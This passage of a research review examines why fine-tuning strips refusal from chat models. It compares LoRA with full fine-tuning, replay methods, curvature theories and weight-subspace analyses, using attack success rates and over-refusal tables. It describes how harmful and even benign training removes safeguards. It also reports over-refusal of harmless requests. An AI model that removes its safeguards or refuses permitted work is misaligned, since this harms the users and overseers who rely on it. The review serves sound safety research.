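The reply is much weaker for requests that the model would have answered anyway. If we treat the start of an answer as a choice between refusing and complying, the training signal towards compliance is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model complies. The signal is therefore 90 times as strong for a request that the model refuses 90% of the time as for one that it refuses 1% of the time. Almost all ordinary instructions and maths problems are of the second kind, so training on them should teach the model very little about whether to refuse.

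Yet training on such data sometimes makes a model less safe. *Safety Offset Learning* also tested 100 harmless examples that earlier researchers had selected because they resembled harmful data inside the model. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of them before training. On a scale from 1 to 5, its harmfulness score on AdvBench was 1.59 after training on them, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary instructions. The increase is modest, but it is hard to explain as a change from refusing to complying, because the model had refused almost none of these examples to begin with.

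Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, made the opposite selection, fully fine-tuning the same model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. The attack success rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%. Resemblance to harmful data seems to make the damage worse, but more than half of the attacks succeeded even when the researchers selected against it.

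Another explanation is that refusals are lost as a side effect of learning a new answer format. Qi and colleagues point out that chat models are very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in many task datasets begin directly with the result. Learning to omit the pleasantry produces large gradients at the start of the answer, which may also disturb refusals because they begin in the same place. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model to summarise conversations, its attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and rose only slightly, to 25.5%, after more than 600.

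### Preserving refusal with continual-learning methods

If refusal is partly lost through ordinary forgetting, methods developed to prevent forgetting should preserve it. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods with rank-8 adapters. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of which paired harmful requests with refusals, and then fine-tuned it on a harmless task. The average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests was 66.0% after school maths, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after labelling the sentiment of film reviews.

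One of the methods was a form of replay, which mixes old material into the new training. The researchers kept a set of safety examples, about 5% of the number of new examples, and penalised the model when its predictions on them differed from its predictions before fine-tuning. Attack success fell to between 0.5% and 0.7% on all three tasks. Accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.0% on maths and from 95.4% to 94.4% on sentiment.

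This result alone doesn't show that forgetting was the cause, because reminders of how to respond to harmful requests would also help if the new data had been teaching compliance. A method called Learning without Forgetting gives better evidence because it uses no safety examples during fine-tuning. It only discourages changes to the model's internal activations on the new task's data. With this method, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time after fine-tuning on maths, instead of 66.0%. Part of the protection may come from the model learning less, since its maths accuracy was 20.4%. But it is hard to see how limiting changes in the way the model processes maths problems could preserve refusal unless much of the loss was a side effect of learning maths.

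When harmful examples made up 10% of the maths data, Learning without Forgetting still held attack success to 2.7%, but at 20% it rose to 55.6%. Replay kept it at 3.5%. The distinction between targeted and collateral loss would predict roughly this result, because limiting side effects is not enough when the data directly teach enough compliance, while replay supplies examples that teach refusal. Alssum and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing harmful examples as a conflict with earlier learning in addition to forgetting.

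The attack success rate after fine-tuning on maths may also be high because the model had received little safety training, which may have made its refusals easier to forget. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's own Llama 2 chat model on the same maths dataset, and its attack success rate rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%. The two studies used different judges and training methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but differences in scoring alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

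Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated replay's ability to keep a model's old behaviour from its ability to teach the model new refusals. They trained two chat models with rank-16 adapters on three harmless tasks in a row (completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions). Averaged over all six task orders, the attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

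They then added 500 replay examples, training the model either to match the original model's predictions on them or to reproduce prescribed refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Attacks" is the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and "over-refusal" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

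| Training | Mistral attacks | Mistral over-refusal | Llama attacks | Llama over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three tasks, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Matching old predictions | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Prescribed answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the old predictions kept both models close to their original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still answered about half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. Training on prescribed answers made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, but it also refused about two-thirds of these harmless requests. A low attack success rate after replay therefore doesn't measure how much of the old safety training survived, because the replay may have added new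 refusals.

Without replay, Llama's over-refusal fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, so it had become less inclined to refuse in general. Either forgetting or learning to comply in general could cause that. The order of the tasks helps distinguish the two explanations. After training on science questions, Llama's attack success rate was 10.4% when they were the first task, but averaged 47.7% when they were the last. The questions and answers were the same in both cases, so what they taught about compliance can't explain the difference by itself. Earlier training must have weakened refusal or made it easier to disturb, which looks more like accumulated forgetting.

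### When low rank should protect refusal

If the learning view is right, LoRA should protect refusal no better than full fine-tuning on harmful data, once both have learned the examples equally well. On data that have nothing to do with compliance, LoRA should protect refusal for the same reasons that it protects other abilities. On general instruction data, its protection should fall somewhere in between, because these data teach some compliance but mostly other things.

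Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA on instruction data from Alpaca. Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 6.2% before training. After 100 examples, the rate was 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, it was 71.2% with full fine-tuning and 44.8% with LoRA. LoRA also gave much lower rates for Qwen-2.5-7B, at 4.5% after 100 examples and 9.1% after 5,000, compared with 63.6% and 57.9% for full fine-tuning.

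These results fit the prediction, but full fine-tuning did unusual damage in this experiment. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after only 100 examples and to 28.0%, close to guessing, after 5,000. LoRA may look protective partly because of this damage, so the LoRA runs are better evidence on their own. After 5,000 examples of LoRA training, Llama's MMLU score had fallen by only about three points, to 65.3%, while its attack success rate had risen by almost 39 points. LoRA evidently protected refusal much less than knowledge. This is what we would expect if instruction data gradually teach compliance, but ordinary forgetting could produce the same gap if refusal is easier to forget.

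Maths problems would make a cleaner test, because a model has little reason to refuse them. Alssum and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on maths, and their model lost most of its refusal, so low rank doesn't guarantee protection even when the data have nothing to do with compliance. Without a fully fine-tuned model for comparison, we can't tell whether LoRA reduced this loss of refusal.

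## The view that direction, size and curvature matter more than rank

A third explanation of the mismatch is that the damage depends on how far an update moves the weights, in which directions, and how steeply the loss on the old behaviour rises along those directions, rather than on the update's rank. An adapter that moves the weights mostly in directions that matter little for general knowledge would then preserve that knowledge, but it would still remove refusal if it moved them even slightly in directions that matter a lot for refusing.

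### Estimating forgetting from curvature

Write all the weights of a trained model as one long list, θ*, and let Δ be the update from fine-tuning. For a small update, the loss on the old behaviour is

L(θ* + Δ) = L(θ*) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + smaller terms

where g is the slope of the old loss and H is its curvature matrix. At a trained solution the slope is zero, because otherwise training could have lowered the loss further. What remains is the standard estimate of forgetting:

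rise in the old loss ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ

The matrix H has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature λᵢ. If the update moves the weights a distance aᵢ along each direction i, the estimate is half the sum of λᵢaᵢ². It therefore depends on the update's size and direction and on the curvature, with no separate term for rank.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 weights, and the refusal loss has a curvature of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along each of the other 9,999. An update of norm 1 along the first direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 1², or 50. An update of norm 10 spread evenly over all the directions moves 0.1 along each. Although it is ten times as large, it raises the loss by only ½ × (100 × 0.01 + 9,999 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 1.

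If the 10,000 weights form a 100 by 100 matrix and each direction is a single entry, the concentrated update changes one entry and so has rank one. The even update also has rank one, because every entry is 0.1. Randomly flipping the signs of the even update's entries would almost certainly raise its rank to 100, but the formula would give the same result because it squares each entry.

Rank can still matter indirectly, by limiting which updates training can reach. But the estimate gives no reason to expect those updates to avoid high-curvature directions. Sliwa and colleagues reduced LoRA's forgetting without changing its rank, using a penalty that is a simplified version of this formula.

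The estimate holds only if the update is small and the model is at a minimum of the old loss. The second condition often fails for refusal. Curvature at a minimum can't be negative, so the estimate never predicts an improvement. But Li and colleagues' Llama model refused more harmful requests after harmless training than before it. That model had probably not finished learning to refuse.

### How an update can bend towards refusal

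*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that fine-tuning would hardly ever damage refusal if it moved the weights in random directions. A random update puts about d/n of its squared norm into any fixed set of d directions out of n, and n is in the billions for a language model. Harmless training does sometimes damage refusal, so its updates can't be random in this sense.

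One possibility is that the new task pushes along the safety directions from the start. The distance moved along them then grows in proportion to training time t, and the refusal loss grows with t². Springer and colleagues are more interested in tasks that start out perpendicular to those directions. They make three assumptions, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- Nearly all the curvature of the refusal loss lies in a few directions.
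- The gradient of the new task has almost no component along those directions at first.
- The curvature of the new task's loss turns this gradient towards them as training proceeds.

A model with two weights is enough to show how the turning works. Weight x matters for the new task, weight y matters for refusal, and both start at zero. Let the loss on the new task be −x − cxy. At the start its slope is −1 for x and zero for y, so training changes only x. But once x has grown, increasing y also lowers the loss, because of the term cxy, and y starts to move. Early in training x is roughly t, so y grows at a rate of ct and reaches ct²/2. If the refusal loss is ½λy², it has then risen by

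λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the rise is 0.125 at t = 1, 2 at t = 2 and 32 at t = 4. Doubling the training time multiplies the rise by 16. The rise grows with the fourth power of time because it is proportional to the square of a distance that grows with the square of time.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their three assumptions, the refusal loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ during some early part of training, whose length the theorem doesn't specify. (The proof treats gradient descent as a smooth flow. It also needs the initial overlap to be small enough that the bending soon outweighs it.)

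Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as "structurally inevitable", which is true only if their assumptions hold. The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating that training will drift into the safety directions. The theorem then gives the speed of that drift. We don't yet know whether real fine-tuning satisfies this assumption. Springer and colleagues didn't measure how the gradient turns, because that would have taken too much computation, and their reported experiments don't test the fourth-power law.

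### What the overlap score catches and misses

They did test the first assumption, estimating curvature with the Fisher information matrix. This matrix is built from the gradients of the model's log-probabilities and equals the curvature when the model is perfectly trained. Using 100 safe answers, they found a few large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones. Some of this concentration was unavoidable, because a matrix built from 100 examples can't have a rank above 100.

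They also tested whether curvature predicts which datasets do damage. For each fine-tuned model they computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix. This is the estimate of forgetting given above, without the factor of one half and with some compression to make the computation feasible. They fine-tuned two chat models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets, and had another model grade how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5.

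With full fine-tuning, the overlap score tracked harmfulness fairly well. Overlap was high for openly harmful examples, bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and low for ordinary instructions, school maths and summaries of conversations. The harmfulness of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was 3.65 to 4.51 after training on the first group and 1.38 to 1.77 after training on the second.

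However, the score failed to identify harmless data that makes a model more harmful, which is the case the theory most needs to explain. One dataset contained 100 harmless Alpaca examples selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. It raised the Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70, but its overlap was not clearly higher than that of the other harmless sets. School maths raised the smaller Qwen model's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 despite its low overlap. The score did catch bad medical advice, but that isn't harmless data in any ordinary sense.

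For LoRA, Springer and colleagues found no clear relation between overlap and harmfulness. They suggest that intruder dimensions may make the original model's curvature a poor guide. This is plausible, but the theory still lacks experimental support for adapters. The Llama model's harmfulness was 1.10 after LoRA training on either maths or summaries, almost the same as before, so some adapters do no measurable damage.

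A high score also doesn't distinguish the effect of an update's direction from the effect of its size. Moving the weights twice as far in the same direction would quadruple the score.

### Safety training can flatten the loss

Guo and colleagues measured curvature before and after training and also compared refusal with answering science questions. They computed Fisher matrices for a Llama chat model on 100 refusals and 100 correct science answers. The strongest direction held an average of 49% of the curvature they measured for refusal and 27% for science. By a standard cutoff, refusal had about 8 important directions and science had about 11.

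Curvature was concentrated for both abilities, and only somewhat more for refusal. This difference may arise because refusals resemble one another more than answers to science questions do, and examples with similar answers tend to have similar gradients.

They then gave the model further safety training on about 10,000 refusal examples. The largest curvature fell about a hundredfold in most layers, so safety training had made the refusal loss much flatter. Next they fine-tuned the whole model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Curvature kept falling in the middle layers but rose in the last ones, by a factor of 11.2 in one matrix of the final layer. For a model trained on science questions, the corresponding factor was 1.2. The attack success rate rose from zero to 59.6%, and accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

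Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training disrupts a narrow route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. They checked which opening words each layer favoured. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. They also copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This second test adds little because the final activation almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would have restored the preference wherever in the network the change had arisen.

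### Where the two accounts conflict

In both papers, a few directions carry most of the curvature of the refusal loss, but the papers differ on how steep those directions are when fine-tuning begins and on what changes afterwards. Springer and colleagues argue that a safety-trained model already sits in a narrow valley, and that the curvature of the new task's loss bends the fine-tuning path towards the valley's walls. Guo and colleagues argue that safety training leaves the model on fairly flat ground, and that training on harmless data then makes the refusal loss itself steeper in the last layers.

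Springer and colleagues allow the curvature of the refusal loss to change during fine-tuning, but they treat this as a correction that alters their result only by a constant factor. A factor of 11 after 100 examples would be a large correction.

The attack success rates don't fit a simple form of either account. If initial curvature determined the damage, reducing it a hundredfold should have almost completely protected refusal from an update of similar size and direction. After fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 59.6% for the flattened model and 75.4% for the original chat model. It was higher still, at 85.7%, for a version with only 256 extra safety examples.

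Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that steers towards regions where the new task's loss is flat. Springer and colleagues' reasoning implies that this should reduce the bending. After 100 Alpaca examples, ASAM lowered the attack success rate from 75.4% to 63.3% for the original Llama chat model, and from 63.6% to 32.7% for Qwen. After 5,000 examples, the benefit had nearly disappeared for Llama (68.5% with ASAM and 71.2% without), and Qwen did slightly worse with ASAM. Curvature therefore seems to affect how quickly refusal fails, at least with little data, but training towards flatter regions doesn't prevent the failure.

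### A confident refusal looks flat

Part of the conflict may come from using a smooth loss to describe a behaviour with a threshold. Let m be the model's margin for refusing, meaning the difference in its internal scores between an opening that refuses and one that complies. If these are the only two options, the probability of refusing is

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and the curvature of the refusal loss with respect to m is p(1 − p). At a margin of 3, the model refuses with a probability of about 95% and the curvature is 0.045. At a margin of 7, the probability is 99.9% and the curvature is 0.0009.

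Safety training that raised the margin from 3 to 7 would therefore reduce the curvature about fiftyfold. But a model that always picks the likelier opening stops refusing when its margin falls below zero, so the shift needed to stop it refusing would only grow from 3 to 7, a little more than double. This could explain why a hundredfold flattening gave Guo and colleagues' model so little protection.

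The same arithmetic shows that the estimate can fail badly for refusal. For a shift from 7 to 0, it predicts that the refusal loss will rise by about 0.02, but the actual rise is 0.69. The estimate uses only the curvature at the starting point, where the loss for a confident refusal is nearly flat because the probability is already close to its maximum.

This also suggests that the sharpening in the last layers could be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause. The Fisher matrix that Guo and colleagues used consists of squared slopes of the refusal loss, which are small when the model refuses confidently and large when it doesn't. They took the later measurement on a model that already complied with most harmful requests. Measuring curvature every few steps would show whether it rises before the model starts complying. This reading has more trouble explaining the location of the change,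 since a general loss of confidence wouldn't obviously sharpen the last layers while the middle ones went on flattening.

A threshold can also make refusal collapse suddenly, without the fourth-power law that Springer and colleagues offer as an explanation. If the margin on a request starts at 3 and falls by 0.5 at every step, the model refuses through step five, reaches the threshold at step six and complies from step seven. If the margins on different requests are similar, this steady drift takes the refusal rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero within a few steps.

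### An angle instead of a rank

Theories built specifically for LoRA disagree about how much rank matters. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes that forgetting depends mainly on θ, the smallest angle between the sets of directions in which two tasks push the weights:

forgetting = α(1 − cos²θ) + β

On artificial tasks built to have chosen angles, predicted forgetting closely matched measured forgetting. Changing the rank from 1 to 32 barely affected forgetting (the standard deviation was 0.8% of the mean), probably because the adapters didn't use all their available rank. At rank 16, the effective rank of their gradients was about 1.3.

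The pattern was looser on real tasks. When Steele trained RoBERTa on five language tasks in sequence, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 8.8 points at rank 4, 11.1 at rank 8 and 10.8 at rank 16. An image model lost 8.6, 13.5 and 12.7 points at the same ranks. Three to five runs at each rank are too few to rule out a moderate effect of rank. Steele argues that rank matters when tasks are similar, and that this explains why Biderman and colleagues found more forgetting at higher ranks.

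In the formula, forgetting increases as two tasks become less alike and is greatest when they are perpendicular. The curvature-based estimate gives no reason to expect this, and Steele says the sign of this effect comes from fitting the data, not from the derivation. Across pairs of image tasks, the correlation was reversed, which Steele attributes to differences in task difficulty.

The formula gives the wrong answer for harmful fine-tuning. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning pair similar requests with opposite responses, so they push the choice between refusing and complying along the same line in opposite directions. The angle between the two sets of directions would be close to zero, because it ignores which way each one points. The formula would then predict forgetting of about β, which was approximately zero in the artificial tasks, but models lose refusal most completely in this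 case.

### Higher rank and more forgetting

Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, reach a different conclusion about rank. They derive equations that predict a two-layer network's errors on two tasks throughout training. The network learns the first task by ordinary training and the second through an adapter, and each task depends on five features. Raising the adapter's rank improved performance on the second task only up to about rank five, but forgetting of the first task kept growing up to rank ten, the highest they tried.

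This is hard to reconcile with Steele's results. Marchetta and colleagues varied the rank at a similarity of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between matching features of the two tasks. Steele found that rank stopped mattering above roughly 38 degrees. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two papers measure angles between different things, but neither looks like a general law.

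Marchetta and colleagues agree that direction matters as well as rank. When they froze the hidden units most important for the first task and let the adapter change only the others, forgetting fell sharply, and the network learned the second task about as well. The network forgot much more when they froze the least important units or a random selection. The methods came out in the same order in a small digit classifier and a larger image network.

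In their experiments, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning only if the first task's features were still spread over many hidden units. Once individual units had specialised in individual features, the adapter reused those units and forgot as much as full fine-tuning did. If refusal depends on a few specialised directions and general knowledge doesn't, LoRA could preserve knowledge and still remove refusal.

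That analogy leaves out a crucial part of the problem. The theory's network has a separate output layer for each task, and the old one stays frozen, so all forgetting comes from changes to shared features. A chat model refuses and complies through the same outputs, and the theory cannot represent how harmful fine-tuning teaches it to give a different answer through those outputs. Marchetta and colleagues also caution against applying the theory's quantitative predictions to large networks.

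### Thresholds in size and depth

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, derive thresholds directly. They model a text's tokens as particles that attract one another and gather into clusters while passing through the layers. An adapter changes the attraction and can move the clusters. Koubbi and colleagues use that movement as a stand-in for forgetting.

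Their first threshold concerns the size of the update. In a model with L layers, each layer moves the tokens by a step proportional to 1/L. If every layer has a random adapter of size η, the pushes from different layers partly cancel, so their sum grows only with √L. Multiplying by the 1/L step size gives a total effect of about η/√L. With 64 layers, adapters of size 0.8 would have a total effect of about 0.1, and adapters of size 8 an effect of about 1. The tokens stay near their original cluster when η is much smaller than √L, and end up measurably displaced when η is about as large as √L.

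The effect of a small change also depends on depth. Tokens can stay in their original clusters for many layers before the differences grow and the clusters break up. Koubbi and colleagues looked for this in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights by recording the first layer where its activations differed from the original model's by more than 20%. During LoRA training, that layer moved from about the 28th to about the 16th.

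Rank affected the Qwen model's loss on ordinary text when the adapters were trained, but not when they were random adapters of equal norm with ranks from 4 to 256. Trained adapters also overlapped more than random ones with the strongest input direction of the original matrices, and at ranks 8 and 32 this overlap increased during training. Rank therefore more likely affects the loss indirectly, by influencing which directions training finds and how far it moves along them.

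The threshold in this theory is probably unrelated to the threshold in refusal. In the theory, crossing the threshold rearranges the representation of the whole text, whereas refusal can disappear with almost no effect on anything else, as it did after Arditi and colleagues' rank-one edit. A model's margin for refusing can fall below zero long before its other abilities reach any threshold of their own.

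### A higher learning rate at the same rank

If rank isn't decisive, changing something else while keeping the rank fixed should change how much refusal survives. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used rank-16 adapters to train three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights on seven harmless tasks, at two learning rates, one ten times the other. All three models lost substantially more safety at the higher learning rate on most of the tasks.

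It also generally improved accuracy on the new task, which gives users a reason to choose it. Shuttleworth and colleagues had found the same danger for general forgetting. A tenfold change in this one setting can greatly affect refusal even though the limit on rank stays the same.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of an update's size from that of its direction. Larger steps probably produced larger updates, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues don't report update norms, and the runs with larger steps may also have found different directions or learned more. Training at both learning rates until the updates had the same norm would help distinguish these possibilities.

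The choice of task mattered as well. At the higher learning rate, the attack success rate for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, was 14.0% after training on translation and 31.0% after training on school maths, although the datasets were similar in size and the rank was the same. The model's initial safety mattered even more. Mistral, by far the least safe of the three models before training, lost a substantial amount of safety even at the lower rate.

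### Do models spring back to pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain why refusal is fragile without mentioning rank or direction. They argue that models revert towards what they learned in pretraining because safety training uses so much less data.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so datasets compete for its capacity. Suppose it compresses N₁ units of pretraining data and N₂ units of safety data, and someone adds a small amount of new data. Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to both old datasets gets worse, by amounts inversely proportional to their sizes:

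N₁ × (loss of fit to pretraining data) ≈ N₂ × (loss of fit to safety data)

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the weaker one stretches further. If the pretraining data were 100,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data would deteriorate about 100,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. In their experiments, further fine-tuning reduced the effects of alignment quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

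The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data. The pretraining data therefore exerts no pull on the weights, however much of it there was. This weakens the theorem's explanation of the mismatch, which relies on refusal training using far less data than pretraining. Biderman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model lost most of its measurable general ability after training on a small set of programming questions. If the pretraining data acted like a very stiff spring, the model should have kept more of that ability.

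Stiffness in this argument is different from curvature in the earlier ones. Ji and colleagues argue that safety is fragile because its spring is weak, while Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility to a steep loss. These claims are compatible because curvature determines how much a given movement of the weights raises the old loss, but it doesn't hold the weights in place when that loss plays no part in training.

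Mixing safety data back into training would add the old loss back to the training objective. If Ji and colleagues are right, the amount of that data should matter. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples. Random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered the average attack success rate of Llama 3 8B from 20.2% to 7.5%. The same number of examples from another safety dataset, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.2%, probably because some of its supposedly safe answers were poor. Since the amount was the same, the difference must come from the content of the examples.

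## Does safety have its own place in the weights?

Finding out which directions harmful updates act on is one way to distinguish the three explanations. If harmful fine-tuning removes refusal by cancelling a low-rank term that safety training added, the update must act on the directions that safety training used. The other two explanations don't require this, because a model could learn to comply through directions that safety training never changed, or an update could push refusal below its threshold by acting on many directions at once.

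When researchers say that safety is located somewhere in a model, they may mean any of three claims:

- An edit at a small site can break refusal.
- Ordinary fine-tuning breaks refusal at that site.
- Protecting that site would preserve refusal during fine-tuning.

There is little doubt that a small edit can break refusal. Arditi and colleagues did it with a rank-one edit, and Wei and colleagues by removing a few isolated ranks. But neither result shows that fine-tuning usually removes safety training by changing the same parts of the weights, or that protecting those parts would prevent the loss.

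### Where harmful updates go

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether harmful updates fall disproportionately along the directions of safety training. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the developer's chat model and split the difference into singular directions. The strongest of these alignment directions span the candidate safety subspace.

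They then fully fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. From each update ΔW they kept only the part in the k strongest alignment directions:

ΔW_kept = UₖUₖᵀΔW

The columns of Uₖ are the k strongest output directions. The controls kept the same number of directions, chosen at random from either the alignment update or a random matrix.

The share of the update's squared norm that lay in the chosen directions grew in proportion to the number of directions, and it was about the same for the strongest directions as for random ones. This held for both maths training and harmful training. If harmful training mainly cancelled a low-rank safety term, a large share of the harmful update should have been in the few strongest directions.

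The part of the harmful update in those directions also had very little effect. Ponkshe and colleagues had another model grade harmfulness from 1 to 5. The whole harmful update raised the score by 0.54 to 1.67, depending on the model, while the part in the strongest 1% of directions raised it by at most 0.09. In Llama 2, that 1% is about 40 directions per matrix, many more than the six that were enough to produce refusal in the LoX experiments.

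The strongest directions mattered more when the researchers kept a quarter of all the directions. The table compares the strongest quarter with a random quarter and with the whole update. "Maths" is accuracy on school problems after maths training, and "harm" is the harmfulness score after harmful training.

| Model | Measure | Before | Strongest quarter | Random quarter | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
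| Llama 3.2 1B | Maths | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.36 |
| | Harm | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.05–3.11 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Maths | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| | Harm | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.65–1.66 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Maths | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| | Harm | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.50–1.55 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| | Harm | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.40–1.44 | 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | Maths | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
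| | Harm | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest alignment directions amplify all learning, both useful and harmful. On this reading, these are simply directions in which any change to the weights has a large effect on behaviour.

That fits the two smallest models well. In the three larger ones, the strongest quarter scored at most one point higher on maths than a random quarter, but was clearly more harmful. In Llama 2 it produced over a third of the full rise in harmfulness, while a random quarter produced about a tenth. So these directions may have a special connection to harmful behaviour. The connection can't be very reliable, though, because when the training data mixed maths with harmful examples, the difference in harmfulness remained clear only in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model.

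### Filtering the harm out of an update

Ponkshe and colleagues also took the update learned from the mixed data, 20% of which was harmful, and removed its strongest alignment directions. This reduced maths accuracy more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate in both cases. If the harm was in the alignment directions, removing them should have reduced harmfulness faster than maths accuracy.

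They checked two Qwen models for side effects. MMLU scores stayed within about a point, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests, so neither general damage nor excessive refusal explains the result. They found the same pattern when they filtered one layer at a time, and in a small Llama model that they had made safe with preference training.

They also compared the updates with one another. For each update, they took as many singular directions as it needed to reach a given share of its squared norm. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, then

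overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

This is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces it would average max(k₁, k₂)/d, where d is the width of the matrix. That is about 0.05 for subspaces of 100 and 200 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. In the developers' chat models, the harmful update overlapped more with the maths update than with the alignment update. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update. They take this as evidence that no region of the weights is specific to safety.

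The overlap test is weaker evidence than the projections. It averages over many directions, so it could easily miss a small site. Two updates with 300 directions each could share three of them exactly, which would add only 0.01 to the overlap. The maths and harmful updates also started from the same chat model with the same training settings, which could make them alike for reasons unrelated to content. And the safety-tuned models weren't very safe. The Llama 2 version scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's own chat model, so the test had little safety to detect in it.

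### What this rules out

The results count against the idea that harmful fine-tuning mostly reverses the strongest changes from chat training, but safety could still have its own place in the weights. The difference between a chat model and its base includes everything the developer taught, such as following instructions and holding a conversation, so the directions that matter for refusal may not be among the strongest. Wei and colleagues instead found such directions from the model's outputs while it was refusing. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested only linear subspaces, and they acknowledge that a nonlinear structure could exist.

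All of their updates came from full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues found that refusal trained through an adapter is nearly perpendicular to the model's main directions, much more so than refusal trained with full fine-tuning. Whether safety has a separate place in the weights may therefore depend on how the developer trained it.

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace in the activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of several datasets. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to those for maths problems. They argue that this is compatible with the discovery of a refusal direction, because a direction can control refusal in one particular model without being specific to safety or staying fixed during further training. That seems right, and for the same reason, being able to break refusal at a site does not mean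 that refusal can be protected there.

Low rank may not be distinctive of safety. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) reports that alignment's effect on activations is only modestly more concentrated than the differences associated with ordinary concepts.

### Refusal returns with clean activations

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *SKIN-DEEP*, is more directly relevant because it studied LoRA adapters trained on harmful examples. It tested rank-16 adapters trained on up to 100 examples in six chat models with about 8 to 14 billion weights. With 100 examples, refusal fell from over 90% to 6% or less in every model.

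The first experiment tested whether the damaged models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier, trained on the original model's activations and applied unchanged to the damaged model. The probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 72 tests, the probe scored between 0.75 and 0.995, and in 67 of them it beat a classifier that used only the words of the prompt.

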